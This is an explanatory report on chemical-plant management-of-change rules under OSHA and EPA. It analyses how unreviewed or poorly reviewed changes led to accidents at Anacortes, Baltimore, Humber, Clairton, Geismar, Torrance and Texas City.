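Federal law requires a pre-startup safety review when a modification is significant enough to change the written process safety information, as the new safe limit does here. The reviewers must confirm that the equipment matches its design specifications, that the procedures are in place and adequate, that the employer has met the MOC requirements, and that every operator has been trained. They find the new hose in place and the trip correctly set, but the night shift has not yet learned the five-minute rule, so the plant waits until it has. These checks must happen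 before hazardous chemicals enter the process, which suits a plant that has shut down for the work. The requirement is harder to apply to a change that someone can make while the plant is running, such as turning up a heater.

After start-up, the coordinator corrects the drawings and safe limits and files the review where the next PHA team can find it. On 31 March, operators return the feed to 45 °C and the trip to 55 °C, and restore the old emergency procedure. The coordinator checks this before closing the file. The production manager will need a new request to keep the hotter feed through the summer.

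No one outside the company had to agree to the change. The procedure worked because somebody asked how well the cooling system performed in summer. A team that used only the winter figure could have filled in the same forms, collected the same signatures and approved the hotter feed for the whole year.

### When a staff or budget cut counts as a change

Paragraph (l) does not mention staffing or money. On 31 March 2009 Richard Fairfax, OSHA's director of enforcement programmes, told the agency's regional administrators in a memorandum that mergers, reorganisations, staff reductions and budget cuts need MOC review only if they alter, or could reasonably be expected to alter, the process chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities of a covered process. The memorandum did not add to the types of change the rule covers.

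If a plant reduces its number of operators, those who remain may be unable to carry out the existing procedures. The employer must then review the change, and may have to rewrite the procedures so that the smaller crew can run the plant safely in normal conditions and emergencies. If a large cut in the maintenance budget forces the plant to inspect its relief valves less often, the employer has changed a maintenance procedure and must review that change too. Replacing a corporate administrator whose job has nothing to do with operations or maintenance does not require MOC.

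This approach keeps MOC from spreading to every personnel decision, but it relies on managers to notice when a cut affects a procedure. Suppose the emergency procedure never specified how many people it needed. A manager could remove one operator from the night shift, see that no document had changed, and conclude that no review was necessary. The memorandum gives little support to that conclusion, because it focuses on whether operators can still follow the procedure, which nobody will know unless someone checks. A budget cut can also cause inspections to fall behind while the written schedule stays the same. The plant would then be violating its maintenance duties, but it might not have made a change that anyone would send for review.

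The vacant works engineer's post at Nypro would have been a difficult case. The memorandum lists changes in staff experience as examples, if they directly affect a covered process. Riggall's departure changed no equipment or chemicals. It would have changed a procedure only if Nypro had given him a written duty that nobody else could perform, such as checking the design of modifications. A firm with poor written procedures would therefore find it easier to conclude that losing its only qualified engineer was not a change.

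### EPA's parallel rule

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has its own MOC rule, 40 CFR 68.75, as part of its Risk Management Program for preventing accidental releases to the air. The rule is nearly identical to OSHA's, with the same exemption, five matters to address, and duties to train people and update documents. EPA deliberately based the strictest tier of its 1996 programme on OSHA's standard, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026), a legal briefing. Like OSHA, EPA does not approve changes in advance.

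OSHA's rule protects employees, while EPA's programme also covers people outside the plant. A firm can normally use one MOC procedure for both, as long as its reviewers consider the risks to neighbours as well as workers.

The EPA duty applies only to that strictest tier, Program 3. EPA's *Prevention Program* (2017), a set of training slides, lists MOC and pre-startup review among the elements of Program 3 but not of Program 2. According to the regulation as reprinted by CustomsMobile, Program 3 covers processes in certain industries and any process under OSHA's standard, unless the process qualifies for the lightest tier. One condition for that tier is that the worst-case release would not reach the public. A process in the lightest tier could therefore be exempt from EPA's MOC rule but still subject to OSHA's.

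### Federal revision in late 2026

Paragraph (l) remains almost exactly as OSHA adopted it in 1992, although the agency has been considering a revision of the standard since August 2013, when President Obama ordered it to identify ways to modernise the rule. OSHA requested information from the public that December, and a small-business panel completed its review in 2016. OSHA then moved the project to its list of long-term actions. OSHA (2022) announced that it had returned the project to the regulatory agenda, and held a public meeting that October. A government timetable reprinted in SAFTENG's *OSHA’s progress in revising the PSM Standard* gave September 2024 as the date for analysing comments. In August 2026, OSHA's *Process Safety Management Rulemaking* still described the agency as researching the rule and analysing comments.

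EPA has moved faster, tightening its programme in 2017, withdrawing much of that in 2019, and tightening it again with *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024). The 2024 amendments did not change the MOC section, but they changed several duties that support it. The rule now expressly requires employers to keep their process safety information up to date, so reviewers of the next change are more likely to work from the right limits and drawings. After a reportable accident, a third party must carry out the plant's next compliance audit, which would cover the MOC system along with the rest of the programme.

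The amendments also give knowledgeable employees the authority to recommend shutting down a unit if they see a potential catastrophic release, and let a qualified operator in charge shut it down. Employees can report unaddressed hazards to EPA anonymously. Employees still cannot veto a change beforehand, but an operator who believed a modification had made the plant dangerous would have a clearer right to act. Plants do not have to comply with the audit and employee provisions until 10 May 2027, according to a later Mondaq briefing, *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

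Many of these provisions may never take effect. On 24 February 2026 EPA proposed to withdraw or reduce much of the 2024 rule. According to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026), EPA would either abolish the requirement for third-party audits, or limit it to plants with two reportable accidents in five years and end it after ten years. Mondaq's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* reports that EPA would also cut back the new consultation duties and the authority to stop work. The article does not list MOC among the main changes. EPA took comments until 10 April and expected to issue a final rule in late 2026, before plants would have to comply with the audit and employee provisions.

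## What accidents followed changes that nobody reviewed?

Paragraph (l) protects a plant only if someone recognises that a change is under way. Before each of the four accidents below, staff changed how a plant ran and considered it ordinary work. The first two happened about six weeks apart in 1998 and are described in the 2001 bulletin of the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The others happened at the Humber refinery in England in 2001 and at a Pennsylvania coke works in 2025.

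### Anacortes, 1998: a drum that was still hot inside

On 24 November 1998 a storm cut off power and steam at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington. The refinery's delayed coker turned tar-like oil into lighter fuels and left solid coke in a drum several storeys high. Workers normally cooled a full drum with steam and then water, opened it at both ends and cut out the coke. The storm left one drum only 7% full. Steam returned about 12 hours later, but by then oil had begun to set in the feed pipe, and operators could not get steam into the drum by the usual route. They let the drum stand overnight instead, planning to open it without the normal cooling.

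Nobody treated this as a change, probably because emptying a drum was routine and the job needed no new equipment. The refinery also had no written procedure for a partly filled drum, so the operators were not departing from any rule. In 1996 workers had put water into a partly filled drum, and water, heavy oil and coke poured out when they opened it. An internal team recommended writing a procedure, but nobody finished it.

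The supervisor remembered what had happened in 1996 and told the night shift not to add water. In the morning he met the operators to decide what to do, with no engineer present. The metal at the bottom of the drum felt cool. Sensors on the drum's outer surface read about 230°F (110°C), compared with 800°F (about 430°C) for a typical full drum. The group decided that they could open the drum safely if they first injected some steam through a hose, although little steam probably got in.

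Only the outer layer had cooled. The bulletin puts the time needed for the whole mass to cool at weeks. It does not print a calculation, but a rough one takes a single line. The depth to which cooling spreads through a solid or a thick tar is about the square root of the time multiplied by the material's thermal diffusivity, a measure of how fast heat moves through it. For heavy oil this is around 10⁻⁷ square metres per second. The power had failed about 37 hours earlier, or 133,000 seconds:

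√(10⁻⁷ × 133,000) ≈ 0.12 metres

The cooling had therefore reached about 12 centimetres into the mass. Cooling time grows with the square of the depth, so reaching half a metre would have taken about a month. In the hot core, oil continued to break down and formed a pocket of pressurised vapour. When an operator lowered the bottom cover, the vapour rushed out and caught fire, killing the supervisor, an operator and four contract workers.

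The group had thought about danger, so they kept the number of people small, and those removing the bolts wore breathing apparatus in case toxic fumes remained in the tar. Reviewers would have had to ask how hot the centre was, what the sensors actually measured, and what would come out if the estimate was wrong. The Board concluded that a team with operating, safety and engineering experience could have avoided the accident. This is believable, because the calculation required no new science and the Board found no need for a hurried decision. But the reviewers would also have had to find another way to empty the drum. Waiting for weeks would have been expensive, adding water had gone badly in 1996, and the bulletin does not say what the team should have done instead.

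### Baltimore, 1998: steam in a blocked reactor

The CONDEA Vista plant in Baltimore made a detergent ingredient using aluminium chloride as the catalyst. About three months before the accident, the plant switched from adding aluminium chloride to adding aluminium powder, which reacted with hydrogen chloride in the reactor to make the catalyst. The powder was denser, and staff initially fed in too much. The stirrer could not keep it suspended, so it settled as sludge and blocked the reactor's bottom outlet. The bulletin does not say whether anyone reviewed the switch to aluminium powder. It mainly criticises how staff tried to clear the blockage.

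Staff first tried high-pressure nitrogen, then several hours of flushing with oil. When these failed, they gave a sample of the sludge to the plant's chemist. He found that it reacted with water, giving off heat and a white gas, but he still judged water the best way to dissolve it. An engineer calculated how much heat the reaction might release. The two recommended adding a large surplus of water, at a ratio of 8 to 1, as fast as possible to absorb the heat. After staff added the water, the temperature reading rose by 5 to 10°C and levelled off, and the chemist and engineer went home.

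That evening the shift supervisor telephoned the process supervisor, who had not been at the plant that day, and they agreed to try a short burst of steam. The one-line written instruction told the night shift to use steam to clear the plug. The night supervisor took this to mean a continuous flow. The plant had no approval step for abnormal situations, so each new attempt could go ahead as part of the same cleaning job. Nobody had studied the use of steam, although the chemist and engineer had studied the use of water.

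Steam supplied both water and heat. The bulletin describes three reactions that could follow, which in simplified form are:

2Al + 6H₂O → 2Al(OH)₃ + 3H₂

AlCl₃ + 3H₂O → Al(OH)₃ + 3HCl

2Al + 6HCl → 2AlCl₃ + 3H₂

Aluminium reacts with hot water to give hydrogen. Aluminium chloride reacts with water to give hydrogen chloride, which reacts with the remaining aluminium to produce more hydrogen and more aluminium chloride. In the laboratory the gas had escaped freely, but the reactor held far more sludge and was much more enclosed. It exploded minutes after the steam was turned on. Nobody was standing near the reactor, but two employees and a contractor suffered burns, another contractor hurt his back, and the damage came to about $13 million.

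A reviewer would have had to ask what the sludge would do when heated, where the gas would go, and how long the steam should run. It would also have been useful to ask where the thermometer was. It sat in a pipe with no flow, so the steady reading that reassured the chemist and engineer was a poor guide to the temperature in the reactor. The Board is more cautious here than about Anacortes, writing that a technical manager "may have detected" the flaws. A manager might well have trusted the chemist, who had seen the sludge react and still recommended water. A review would more likely have helped with the steam. A written approval would have had to give a duration, which would have corrected the night supervisor's misunderstanding, although nobody had established that even a short burst was safe.

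### Humber, 2001: a water jet and a bend in a pipe

At the Humber refinery, then run by Conoco, a change caused an accident almost 20 years after it was made. The Health and Safety Executive's *Public Report of the Fire and Explosion at the ConocoPhillips Humber Refinery* traces the accident to a change in a unit that separated light gases. Soon after the unit started up in 1981, salts or similar deposits began to foul its heat exchangers. The company decided to wash the deposits out by injecting water into the six-inch gas pipe upstream. Staff connected the water to an existing one-inch vent, 67 centimetres before a right-angle bend. They fitted nothing to disperse the water, so it entered as a jet.

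The refinery already had a change procedure, under which process engineers circulated a technical memorandum to a list of approvers. Nobody wrote one for the water injection. The regulator thought the work had "the hallmarks of a 'quick fix'", because using the vent let the unit keep running with little or no interruption. It cited the missing memorandum as support for this view, which is somewhat circular. It also reported that a detailed study of the fouling had come first, so the engineers may have considered the deposits carefully but overlooked the effect on the pipe.

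Later changes involved no construction. The water ran continuously from the early 1980s until 1995, when staff decided to use it only as needed. In 2000 or early 2001 they returned to continuous use. The production department saw the fouling as a processing problem, and nobody reviewed either change or told the people responsible for corrosion.

A coating of iron sulphide on the inside of the steel pipe protected it from corrosive substances in the gas. The water washed this coating off along the outer curve of the bend, and the exposed metal wore away. The wall there had been 7 to 8 millimetres thick, and investigators found only 0.3 millimetres left at the thinnest point. The stress in a pipe wall is roughly inversely proportional to its thickness, so at the same pressure a wall that thin would carry about 25 times its original stress.

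The bend burst on 16 April 2001, and the gas exploded 20 to 30 seconds later. The blast badly damaged buildings up to 400 metres away and led to around 370 reports of damage outside the refinery. Nobody was seriously injured. It was Easter Monday, with about 185 people on site instead of the usual 800, and most of them were indoors. The company pleaded guilty to two safety offences and was fined £800,000 for them.

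A review in 1981 would have had to ask what a jet of water would do to the next bend, and who would check the metal. A review of the later switches would have had to ask whether the inspectors knew that the water was on. For much of the time they did not:

- In 1992 the company warned the refinery that carbon steel pipes near water injection points were vulnerable. The corrosion engineer checked the systems in continuous use, but left this one out because he believed it was out of service.
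- In 1994 an inspector found pitting at the injection point and recommended frequent checks. The inspection did not include the bend, and nobody followed up the recommendation.
- By 1996 the inspection department wrongly believed that someone had sealed off the injection point.
- In November 2000 a new risk study also left out the injection point. It still rated the pipe as high risk, and staff planned an inspection for July 2001, three months after the pipe burst.

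Nobody had inspected the bend in 20 years. The Health and Safety Executive concluded that a change review could have identified the corrosion risk, but it was more confident about inspection, which it said would have made such an accident very unlikely if done under a proper regime. The most useful result of a review might therefore have been an entry in the inspectors' database. Reviewers in 1995 could also have used the company's warning about injection points, which had not been issued in 1981.

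The regulator missed the problem too. In 1996 it audited the refinery's safety management, with a focus on corrosion. It made 12 recommendations but concluded that the company had a well-developed system.

### Clairton, 2025: water in place of steam

U.S. Steel's works at Clairton, Pennsylvania, heats coal in ovens to make coke and burns some of the resulting gas to heat them. Residue from the gas collects in valves and can stop them from closing. Workers used steam to loosen the residue, and the company's valve procedure mentioned steam at no more than 10 pounds per square inch. When steam failed, maintenance might have to wait, so workers began washing valves with pressurised water. They had done this for at least three years before an explosion there on 11 August 2025, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Coke Oven Gas Explosion at U.S. Steel Clairton Coke Works* (2026).

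The Board found that neither U.S. Steel nor its cleaning contractor, MPW, had written a procedure for water washing or analysed its hazards. It did not describe this as a failure of MOC, and its list of ten process safety elements that U.S. Steel neglected does not include MOC. But workers had replaced low-pressure steam with a higher-pressure source, which fits the definition of an unreviewed change. U.S. Steel told Chemical Processing for *Lessons from the 2025 Clairton Coke Explosion* that it had since improved its MOC programme "to better assess procedural changes".

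Water washing spread because it worked, and one worker called it the status quo. Managers approved another procedure that mentioned high-pressure water without explaining how to use it. Two weeks before the accident, nine U.S. Steel employees and three contractors met to approve a plan to replace a nearby cracked valve. The plan relied on a 1953 cast-iron valve to shut off the gas but did not include washing that valve. A supervisor later decided to test and wash it before the job. None of the people who washed it had attended the meeting.

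The valve had two parallel gates, and MPW's truck pumped water into the space between them. As workers lowered the gates, they closed the water's way out while the pump was still running. This kind of pump pushes out a fixed volume with each stroke, whatever the resistance. Water compresses by only about 0.016% when the pressure on it rises by 50 psi, which was the valve's full rating. In a rigid container holding 100 litres of water, adding 16 millilitres, about a tablespoon, would raise the pressure that much. A real valve stretches slightly and may contain some gas, so it would take more water, but a pump truck could supply that very quickly.

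The cast iron cracked all the way round. About 19 pounds (9 kilograms) of gas escaped and exploded beneath control rooms and a break room less than 20 feet above the pipe. Two employees died, 11 people were injured, and the damage cost an estimated $52.5 million. The Board concluded that safer buildings, or buildings further away, could have prevented the deaths or made the injuries less severe.

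Reviewers would have had to ask what pressure the pump could reach, what the valve could withstand, and where the water would go once the gates closed. These questions do not depend much on hindsight, because the valve's rating was known and an existing fire-safety standard for cleaning flammable gas pipes called for a written procedure and an independent check of its hazards. MPW did analyze hazards that day, but the analysis covered the usual risks to workers from jobs such as water blasting and vacuuming.

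It is less clear whether the law required a review. U.S. Steel had treated its coke oven gas as not covered by the federal process safety rule. The Board thinks the rule probably applies, and OSHA cited the company under it, but U.S. Steel is contesting the citations.

### How a change escapes notice

All four accidents began with a blockage or a deposit, and staff dealt with it by putting water or steam into the equipment in a way that nobody had properly assessed. Such a change is hard to recognise because the person making it is trying to get the plant back to normal and thinks of the remedy as maintenance. The managers at Flixborough thought of their bypass in much the same way. Even the Board put the word "change" in quotation marks when it described the decision at Anacortes.

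An improvised method also becomes harder to recognise as improvised the longer it lasts. At Anacortes and Baltimore, staff had hours or days to notice that they were doing something new. By 2025, a worker at Clairton could have learned water washing as the normal way to prepare a valve. Sylvia Johnson, a member of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026), described the workers as "routinely performing a task incorrectly", but they had no correct written method to compare it with. Each successful wash made the method look safer, although it may have succeeded only because the water still had a way out.

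Once a change has become routine, the plant needs something other than MOC to find it. A periodic process hazard analysis might do so. U.S. Steel did one on this gas system every five years from 1998 to 2018, but it did not do the next, which would have been due in 2023. Workers were already washing valves with water by then. A good team might have discovered this by asking operators how they prepared a valve, but not by reading only the written procedure, which described using steam.

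Changes in where people work can also escape attention, though they can make a job more dangerous even when the equipment stays the same. At the PEMEX Deer Park refinery in Texas, managers moved workers from a unit that had shut down to one that still contained hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas, within the same day. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called this an "abrupt change" and found that it led the workers to believe they were still in the shut-down unit.

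The 2001 bulletin recommends written limits for all common tasks, and training so that operators know when they have crossed one. It also quotes 1989 guidance from AIChE's process safety centre, published nine years before the two accidents, which called for a "variance procedure". Staff would explain any planned departure from normal practice, its hazards, the precautions and how long it would last, and a suitable manager would approve it. Under such a procedure, the night supervisor at Baltimore should have received a fuller explanation than the one line provided.

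But limits and variance procedures work best when there is a normal practice to depart from. Anacortes had no procedure for a partly filled drum, and Clairton had none for washing a valve with water. A plant could treat the lack of a procedure as a reason to stop and call someone in. The rule would have to apply only to hazardous jobs, such as opening a vessel or connecting an outside source of pressure, or it would delay much of the site's maintenance. Applying it at Anacortes could have taken little extra effort, since the supervisor had already called a meeting and only had to add an engineer.

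These accidents don't show how often an unreviewed change does harm, because investigators study the improvised repairs that end in explosions, and few people record the ones that don't. Investigators also know afterwards which question mattered, whereas a reviewer would have had to pick it out from many others. Staff at the Humber refinery, for example, did fill in a change form for the water injection in February 2000, because they wanted to enlarge the opening that controlled the flow. They were mistaken about its existing size and reduced the flow instead. The review revealed that the records of the water system were wrong, but nobody saw why this mattered or asked what the water was doing to the pipe.

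## Why did some changes go wrong even though they were reviewed?

Fourteen months before the pipe burst at the Humber refinery, staff filled in a change form for the water injection and missed the danger. Ineffective reviews also preceded explosions at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, in 2005, at a Williams chemical plant in Geismar, Louisiana, in 2013, and at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, in 2015. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigated all three. Its findings suggest six ways in which a review can fail even when all the signatures are in place:

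1. The review takes place after the change.
2. The reviewers ask too narrow a question.
3. The wrong people do the reviewing.
4. An identical replacement preserves an old hazard.
5. Nobody completes the actions that the reviewers called for.
6. The person who approves the change is under pressure to keep the plant producing.

The CSB did not draw up this list, and the three cases support some items much better than others.

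### A review that began after the start-up

The Geismar plant made ethylene and propylene, the raw materials for many plastics. One of its columns separated propylene from propane, using heat from two large heat exchangers called reboilers. Hot water ran through about 3,000 tubes inside each reboiler and boiled the propane in the shell around them. The original 1967 design had no valves between the reboilers and the column, so a relief valve on top of the column also protected both reboilers.

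The water left tar in the tubes, and Williams had to stop the column whenever the reboilers needed cleaning. In 2000 managers approved $270,000 for valves on six heat exchangers, including these two, so that one reboiler could run while the other stood by, clean. But closing the valves on a reboiler's shell would also cut it off from the relief valve. If hot water then flowed through the tubes while the shell contained liquid propane, the propane would expand with no outlet.

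According to the CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016), Williams installed the valves during a shutdown that ended on 20 February 2001. It began the MOC review on 2 March and approved the change on 6 April, although federal law and company policy both required the review to come first. The CSB concluded that Williams did the review to satisfy a regulation rather than to find hazards.

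Objecting during a late review is awkward because it means undoing work the firm has already paid for and is using. But the timing doesn't fully explain what went wrong at Geismar. The reviewers approved the change without identifying the hazard, and they still had 12 years to add a relief valve before anyone was hurt.

The checklist questions were a bigger problem. Managers from six departments marked each item "yes", "no" or "n/a". One item was whether the new valves needed car seals, which lock a valve open or shut so that nobody can move it without authorisation. The reviewers answered no. The checklist included no other protection against excess pressure, so nothing on it prompted them to consider a separate relief valve for each reboiler.

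The reviewers also decided that the operating procedures were adequate. The plant had only a generic start-up procedure for reboilers, last revised in 1996, which assumed that the process fluid was inside the tubes, but in these reboilers it was outside. An operator who followed the procedure's diagram could therefore heat the propane before opening a path for it to escape. The reviewers also decided that the change didn't need a PHA, which the CSB considered the best opportunity to find the hazard.

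The CSB found that the answers "focused largely on managing documentation and maintenance requirements for the new valves". The danger was in the reboilers, which nobody had modified, and the valves had no obvious fault. Williams probably made the danger harder to see by sending the form to reviewers one at a time, often in their own offices. There was no meeting where an operator might have explained to an engineer that one reboiler would stand idle for years with its valves shut.

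The pre-startup safety review, on 1 February, had been no better. Managers approved its form even though the reviewers had left several of the 21 questions blank, including whether the relief valves were correctly connected and whether anyone had done a process hazard analysis (PHA).

### An action marked complete

Later reviews gave Williams several more chances to catch the hazard. In 2001 a process hazard analysis (PHA) team considered what would happen if someone closed the reboiler valves by mistake, and expected only a minor upset. In 2006 another team recognised that the reboilers might not have enough pressure relief. It recommended that Williams consider locking open at least one valve on each reboiler, which would restore the path to the relief valve on the column.

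The PHA leader wrongly believed that both reboilers ran at the same time. Staff who knew that one was always on standby would have found it odd to lock its valve open, because the idle vessel would fill with propane. They locked open a valve on the running reboiler only. In January 2010, more than three years after the recommendation, Williams marked the action complete. Locking the valve open with a car seal was a change that required MOC and a pre-startup review, but Williams did neither. If someone had checked the work in the field, they might have noticed that a seal was missing.

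In 2008, an engineer from an outside firm studied the plant's relief valves and found the same hazard. She explained it in an email to a Williams project engineer and suggested either locking the valves open or adding relief devices. Williams did not open a new action, because it thought the one from 2006 would deal with the problem.

The 2011 PHA team relied on the company's tracking system, recorded that both reboilers had locked-open valves, and rated a rupture "improbable". It asked only for a correction to the drawing. The next year the records coordinator noticed that the plant's list of car seals covered only the running reboiler, and added a note to the drawing saying so. The drawing now correctly showed that the standby reboiler had no protection, and managers closed this action too.

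On 13 June 2013 the standby reboiler had been offline for 16 months. Liquid propane had entered its shell, either through a leaking valve or because someone had opened one by mistake. The flow of hot water to the running reboiler was falling, and a supervisor went to investigate. At 8:33 am he probably opened the hot-water valves on the standby reboiler. About three minutes later its shell, which had a maximum working pressure of 300 pounds per square inch, burst at a pressure of at least 674. The supervisor and an operator died, and 167 people reported injuries.

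So many of the Geismar reviews failed because they were not independent. If six independent reviews each had an even chance of leaving a hazard in place, all six would do so only once in 64 times. But Williams relied on the 2006 action to answer the 2008 warning, and the 2011 team relied on the record of that action. A single mistake in carrying out the work therefore undid the benefit of two correct findings and misled a third team. Someone could have found the mistake by going to the reboilers and counting the seals. The evidence for this kind of failure is strong, because people had identified the hazard and recommended a remedy years before the accident.

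### An old approval for a changed plant

The Torrance refinery's catalytic cracking unit used a powdered catalyst to break heavy oil into lighter products, mainly petrol. The catalyst circulated between a reactor, which contained oil vapour, and a regenerator, which contained air. Gas from the regenerator passed through an electrostatic precipitator, which removes dust using charged plates. The plates spark in normal operation, so a mixture of oil vapour and air must never reach them.

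On 16 February 2015 the expander, a machine driven by gas from the regenerator, vibrated so badly that the unit switched automatically to standby. Two barriers, a plug of catalyst on top of a closed valve and a flow of steam, should then have kept oil vapour out of the regenerator. The steam was meant to keep the pressure in the reactor higher than in the neighbouring distillation column, where oil remained.

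Managers wanted workers to enter the expander to find out what was wrong. The refinery's rules normally required a solid metal plate in each connecting pipe before anyone went in, but fitting one at the inlet meant removing a section of pipe. When ExxonMobil faced the same problem in 2012, its engineers wrote a "variance", a temporary exception to the rules, approved by managers, and the job went well. In 2015 a manager asked five colleagues, one at a time, to approve the same document. The CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) found that none of them considered whether the unit was still in the same condition as in 2012.

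The catalyst had worn a gap of about 16 square inches in the valve, which had been in service for more than six years. In its own document on the valve, ExxonMobil assumed four to five years between overhauls. The catalyst plug drained through the gap within minutes of the shutdown. A leaking heat exchanger had also raised the pressure in the column, so the steam had to hold back more pressure than in 2012.

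On the morning of 18 February, steam was blowing out of an open joint where workers needed to fit a plate. One manager wrote in notes that morning, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?" This was the right question, but the work went on. To make the joint safe to approach, a supervisor had the steam reduced, and the total flow to the reactor fell from about 45,000 pounds an hour to about 18,000. That was nine times the variance's minimum of 2,000, but it was too little to keep the oil vapour back.

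The main adjustable steam supply was down to about 7,500 pounds an hour, close to the roughly 7,000 that operators had used safely in 2012, when the plug was in place. This time, oil vapour flowed back through the reactor and the worn valve to the precipitator, which exploded at 8:48 am. Four contractors sought first aid for injuries suffered while running away, and a large piece of debris landed beside tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. The refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year, which cost California motorists an estimated $2.4 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery*.

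The wrong people may have reviewed the plan. All five approvers were managers, and the operators who ran the unit had no part in evaluating the steam flow. The CSB thinks the operators might have been more familiar with the higher flow normally used on standby. This is plausible, but there is no record of an operator objecting. Someone who knew the valve's maintenance history might have been more useful, since the refinery tested the valve only by partly closing it, which did not show whether it could seal.

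The original variance made a proper check harder. The engineers who produced it in 2012 had agreed that the job needed both the steam and the catalyst plug. But the variance required a closed valve without mentioning the plug, and gave no analysis to support the minimum steam flow. Five managers reading it three years later could confirm that the valve was closed without learning that the approval depended on the plug. An expiry date would have helped, as it does with other temporary changes, and so would a list of conditions to verify before each use.

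Torrance is a borderline case of a reviewed change. The CSB's *US Chemical Safety Board Finds Multiple Safety Deficiencies* says that ExxonMobil reused the variance without an MOC review. In that respect the accident resembles the unreviewed changes at Anacortes and Clairton. But the managers at Torrance knew they were departing from the rules and sought approval. They seem to have treated the earlier approval as proof that someone had already done the analysis.

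### A new drum with an old hazard

On 23 March 2005, workers at Texas City were restarting a unit that raised the octane of petrol ingredients. For more than three hours, they pumped liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out, while faulty instruments failed to show how full it was. The tower overflowed, and its relief valves sent the liquid to a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to collect such discharges. The drum's stack was open to the air, and liquid shot out of the top and formed a flammable cloud, which exploded. The CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that 15 people died and 180 were injured.

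The blowdown system dated from the 1950s, and nobody had connected it to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely. The refinery's previous owner, Amoco, replaced the drum in 1997 with an identical one. The CSB notes in a later summary of the case that Amoco's safety standards recommended connecting the drum to a flare when making such a major modification, but that the company did not do so.

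An identical drum would ordinarily count as a replacement in kind, exempt from MOC. The danger at Texas City came from keeping to the specification, not from departing from it as with the gasket. Under the in-kind test, nobody has to ask whether the specification is still good enough.

Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion* reports that OSHA had cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe in 1992 because it vented flammable material directly into the atmosphere. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, investigators concluded that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe. This closely links the old design to the deaths, but it is less clear that the exemption was to blame, since Amoco's standards already pointed to a flare. The investigators also found that cost had discouraged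 officials from installing one, so a full review might have reached the same decision.

### Trailers, staffing and production pressure

All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near temporary office trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the blowdown drum. BP used its MOC procedure to decide where trailers could stand, and the CSB found problems in how the refinery applied it. Reviewers needed to ask what the nearby equipment might release. Since 1995, four serious releases from the drum and stack had formed clouds at ground level, though none had caught fire. These releases were a warning about placing anything nearby, but people could also have taken them as evidence that such clouds would not ignite.

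Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* lists the trailers' position among the factors without which, in BP's view, the accident would not have happened. The CSB reported that BP then adopted a policy of removing trailers from hazardous process areas. This largely took the decision away from individual reviewers. A firm rule is harder to misapply than a case-by-case review, but it is only practical when the safer choice is easy to specify in advance. Banning trailers beside a blowdown drum is simple because nobody needs them there. A similar rule would be harder to write for valves, which a plant needs and whose safety depends on where they are.

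BP also did not properly assess how organisational changes would affect safety. It had sought budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005, when much of the equipment was in disrepair, and the refinery had reduced its staffing and operator training. Each decision might have looked acceptable on its own, especially to managers who saw the refinery's very low rate of personal injuries as evidence that it was safe. After the accident, the CSB recommended that OSHA require MOC for organisational changes. In a 2009 memorandum, OSHA required it only for organisational changes that affect a covered process.

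The clearest evidence of production pressure comes from the start-up. Supervisors knew that the tower's level transmitter was faulty, but they signed off equipment checks that no one had done. The CSB took this as a sign of how common production pressure was at the refinery. The signatures show that a supervisor could sign for a safeguard while knowing it was unreliable. But they were for maintenance checks rather than an MOC review, so they do not prove that anyone approved a change because of production pressure.

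The evidence from the other two accidents is weaker. Williams installed its valves to avoid shutdowns, and ExxonMobil did not consider fully shutting down the unit when it wrote the 2012 variance. Both firms had a financial reason to accept the more convenient option. Well-run plants have the same reason, so having it does not prove that it affected anyone's judgement.

### Failures of execution, or of internal review?

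A defender of internal review could reply that these firms failed to follow their own procedures. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws a similar lesson from Geismar and calls for "a rigorous management of change (MoC) review" before any change. The CSB's remedies also leave the decision with the company. For Torrance, the CSB recommended that a team including an operator and a safety representative discuss every proposed variance. If the team could not agree that a variance was safe, higher-level management would decide.

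Much of the evidence supports this reply, because the firms already had the knowledge to prevent these accidents. Williams had a policy requiring review before a change, Amoco had a standard recommending a flare, and ExxonMobil had a document predicting how the valve would wear. Williams later made several of the obvious improvements. Its reviewers now meet as a group, its tracking system links each PHA action to the MOC and pre-startup paperwork, and each reboiler has its own relief valve. An employee told the CSB that the meetings produced a much better hazard review, although the company had an interest in saying so.

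Even if Williams had sealed valves open on both reboilers, as the 2006 team suggested, the plant would have had weaker protection than a relief valve provides. AIChE guidance cited by the CSB assumes that a car seal fails one time in ten when it is needed, and a relief valve one time in 100. An industry standard of the time allowed either, with a vague caution about relying on people to keep valves open, so a careful reviewer in 2006 could have followed the rules and still chosen the weaker protection. The standard's 2014 edition generally required a relief device where closing a valve could cause excessive pressure.

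A more serious objection is that nobody outside the firm could insist on a good review. The engineer who studied Geismar's relief valves in 2008 had the expertise and independence that the earlier reviewers lacked, and she found the hazard. But she could only report it to the company. If the plant had needed her signature to keep running, Williams would have had to show her the second seal. A firm could give an outside engineer or its own safety department the power to stop a unit, so the signature would not have to be a government official's.

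Government oversight had its own failures. OSHA inspected Texas City several times in the years before 2005, mostly after deaths, without recognising that a disaster was likely. After the explosion it found 301 violations of the most serious kind and fined BP $21 million. The CSB found that few OSHA inspectors had the training to examine such plants. At Geismar the fines after the accident came to $36,000, less than one-seventh of what Williams had budgeted for the valves. These facts count against relying on inspections and penalties to make firms review changes properly. They are much weaker evidence against requiring a regulator to accept a change before it is made, because OSHA never had that job.

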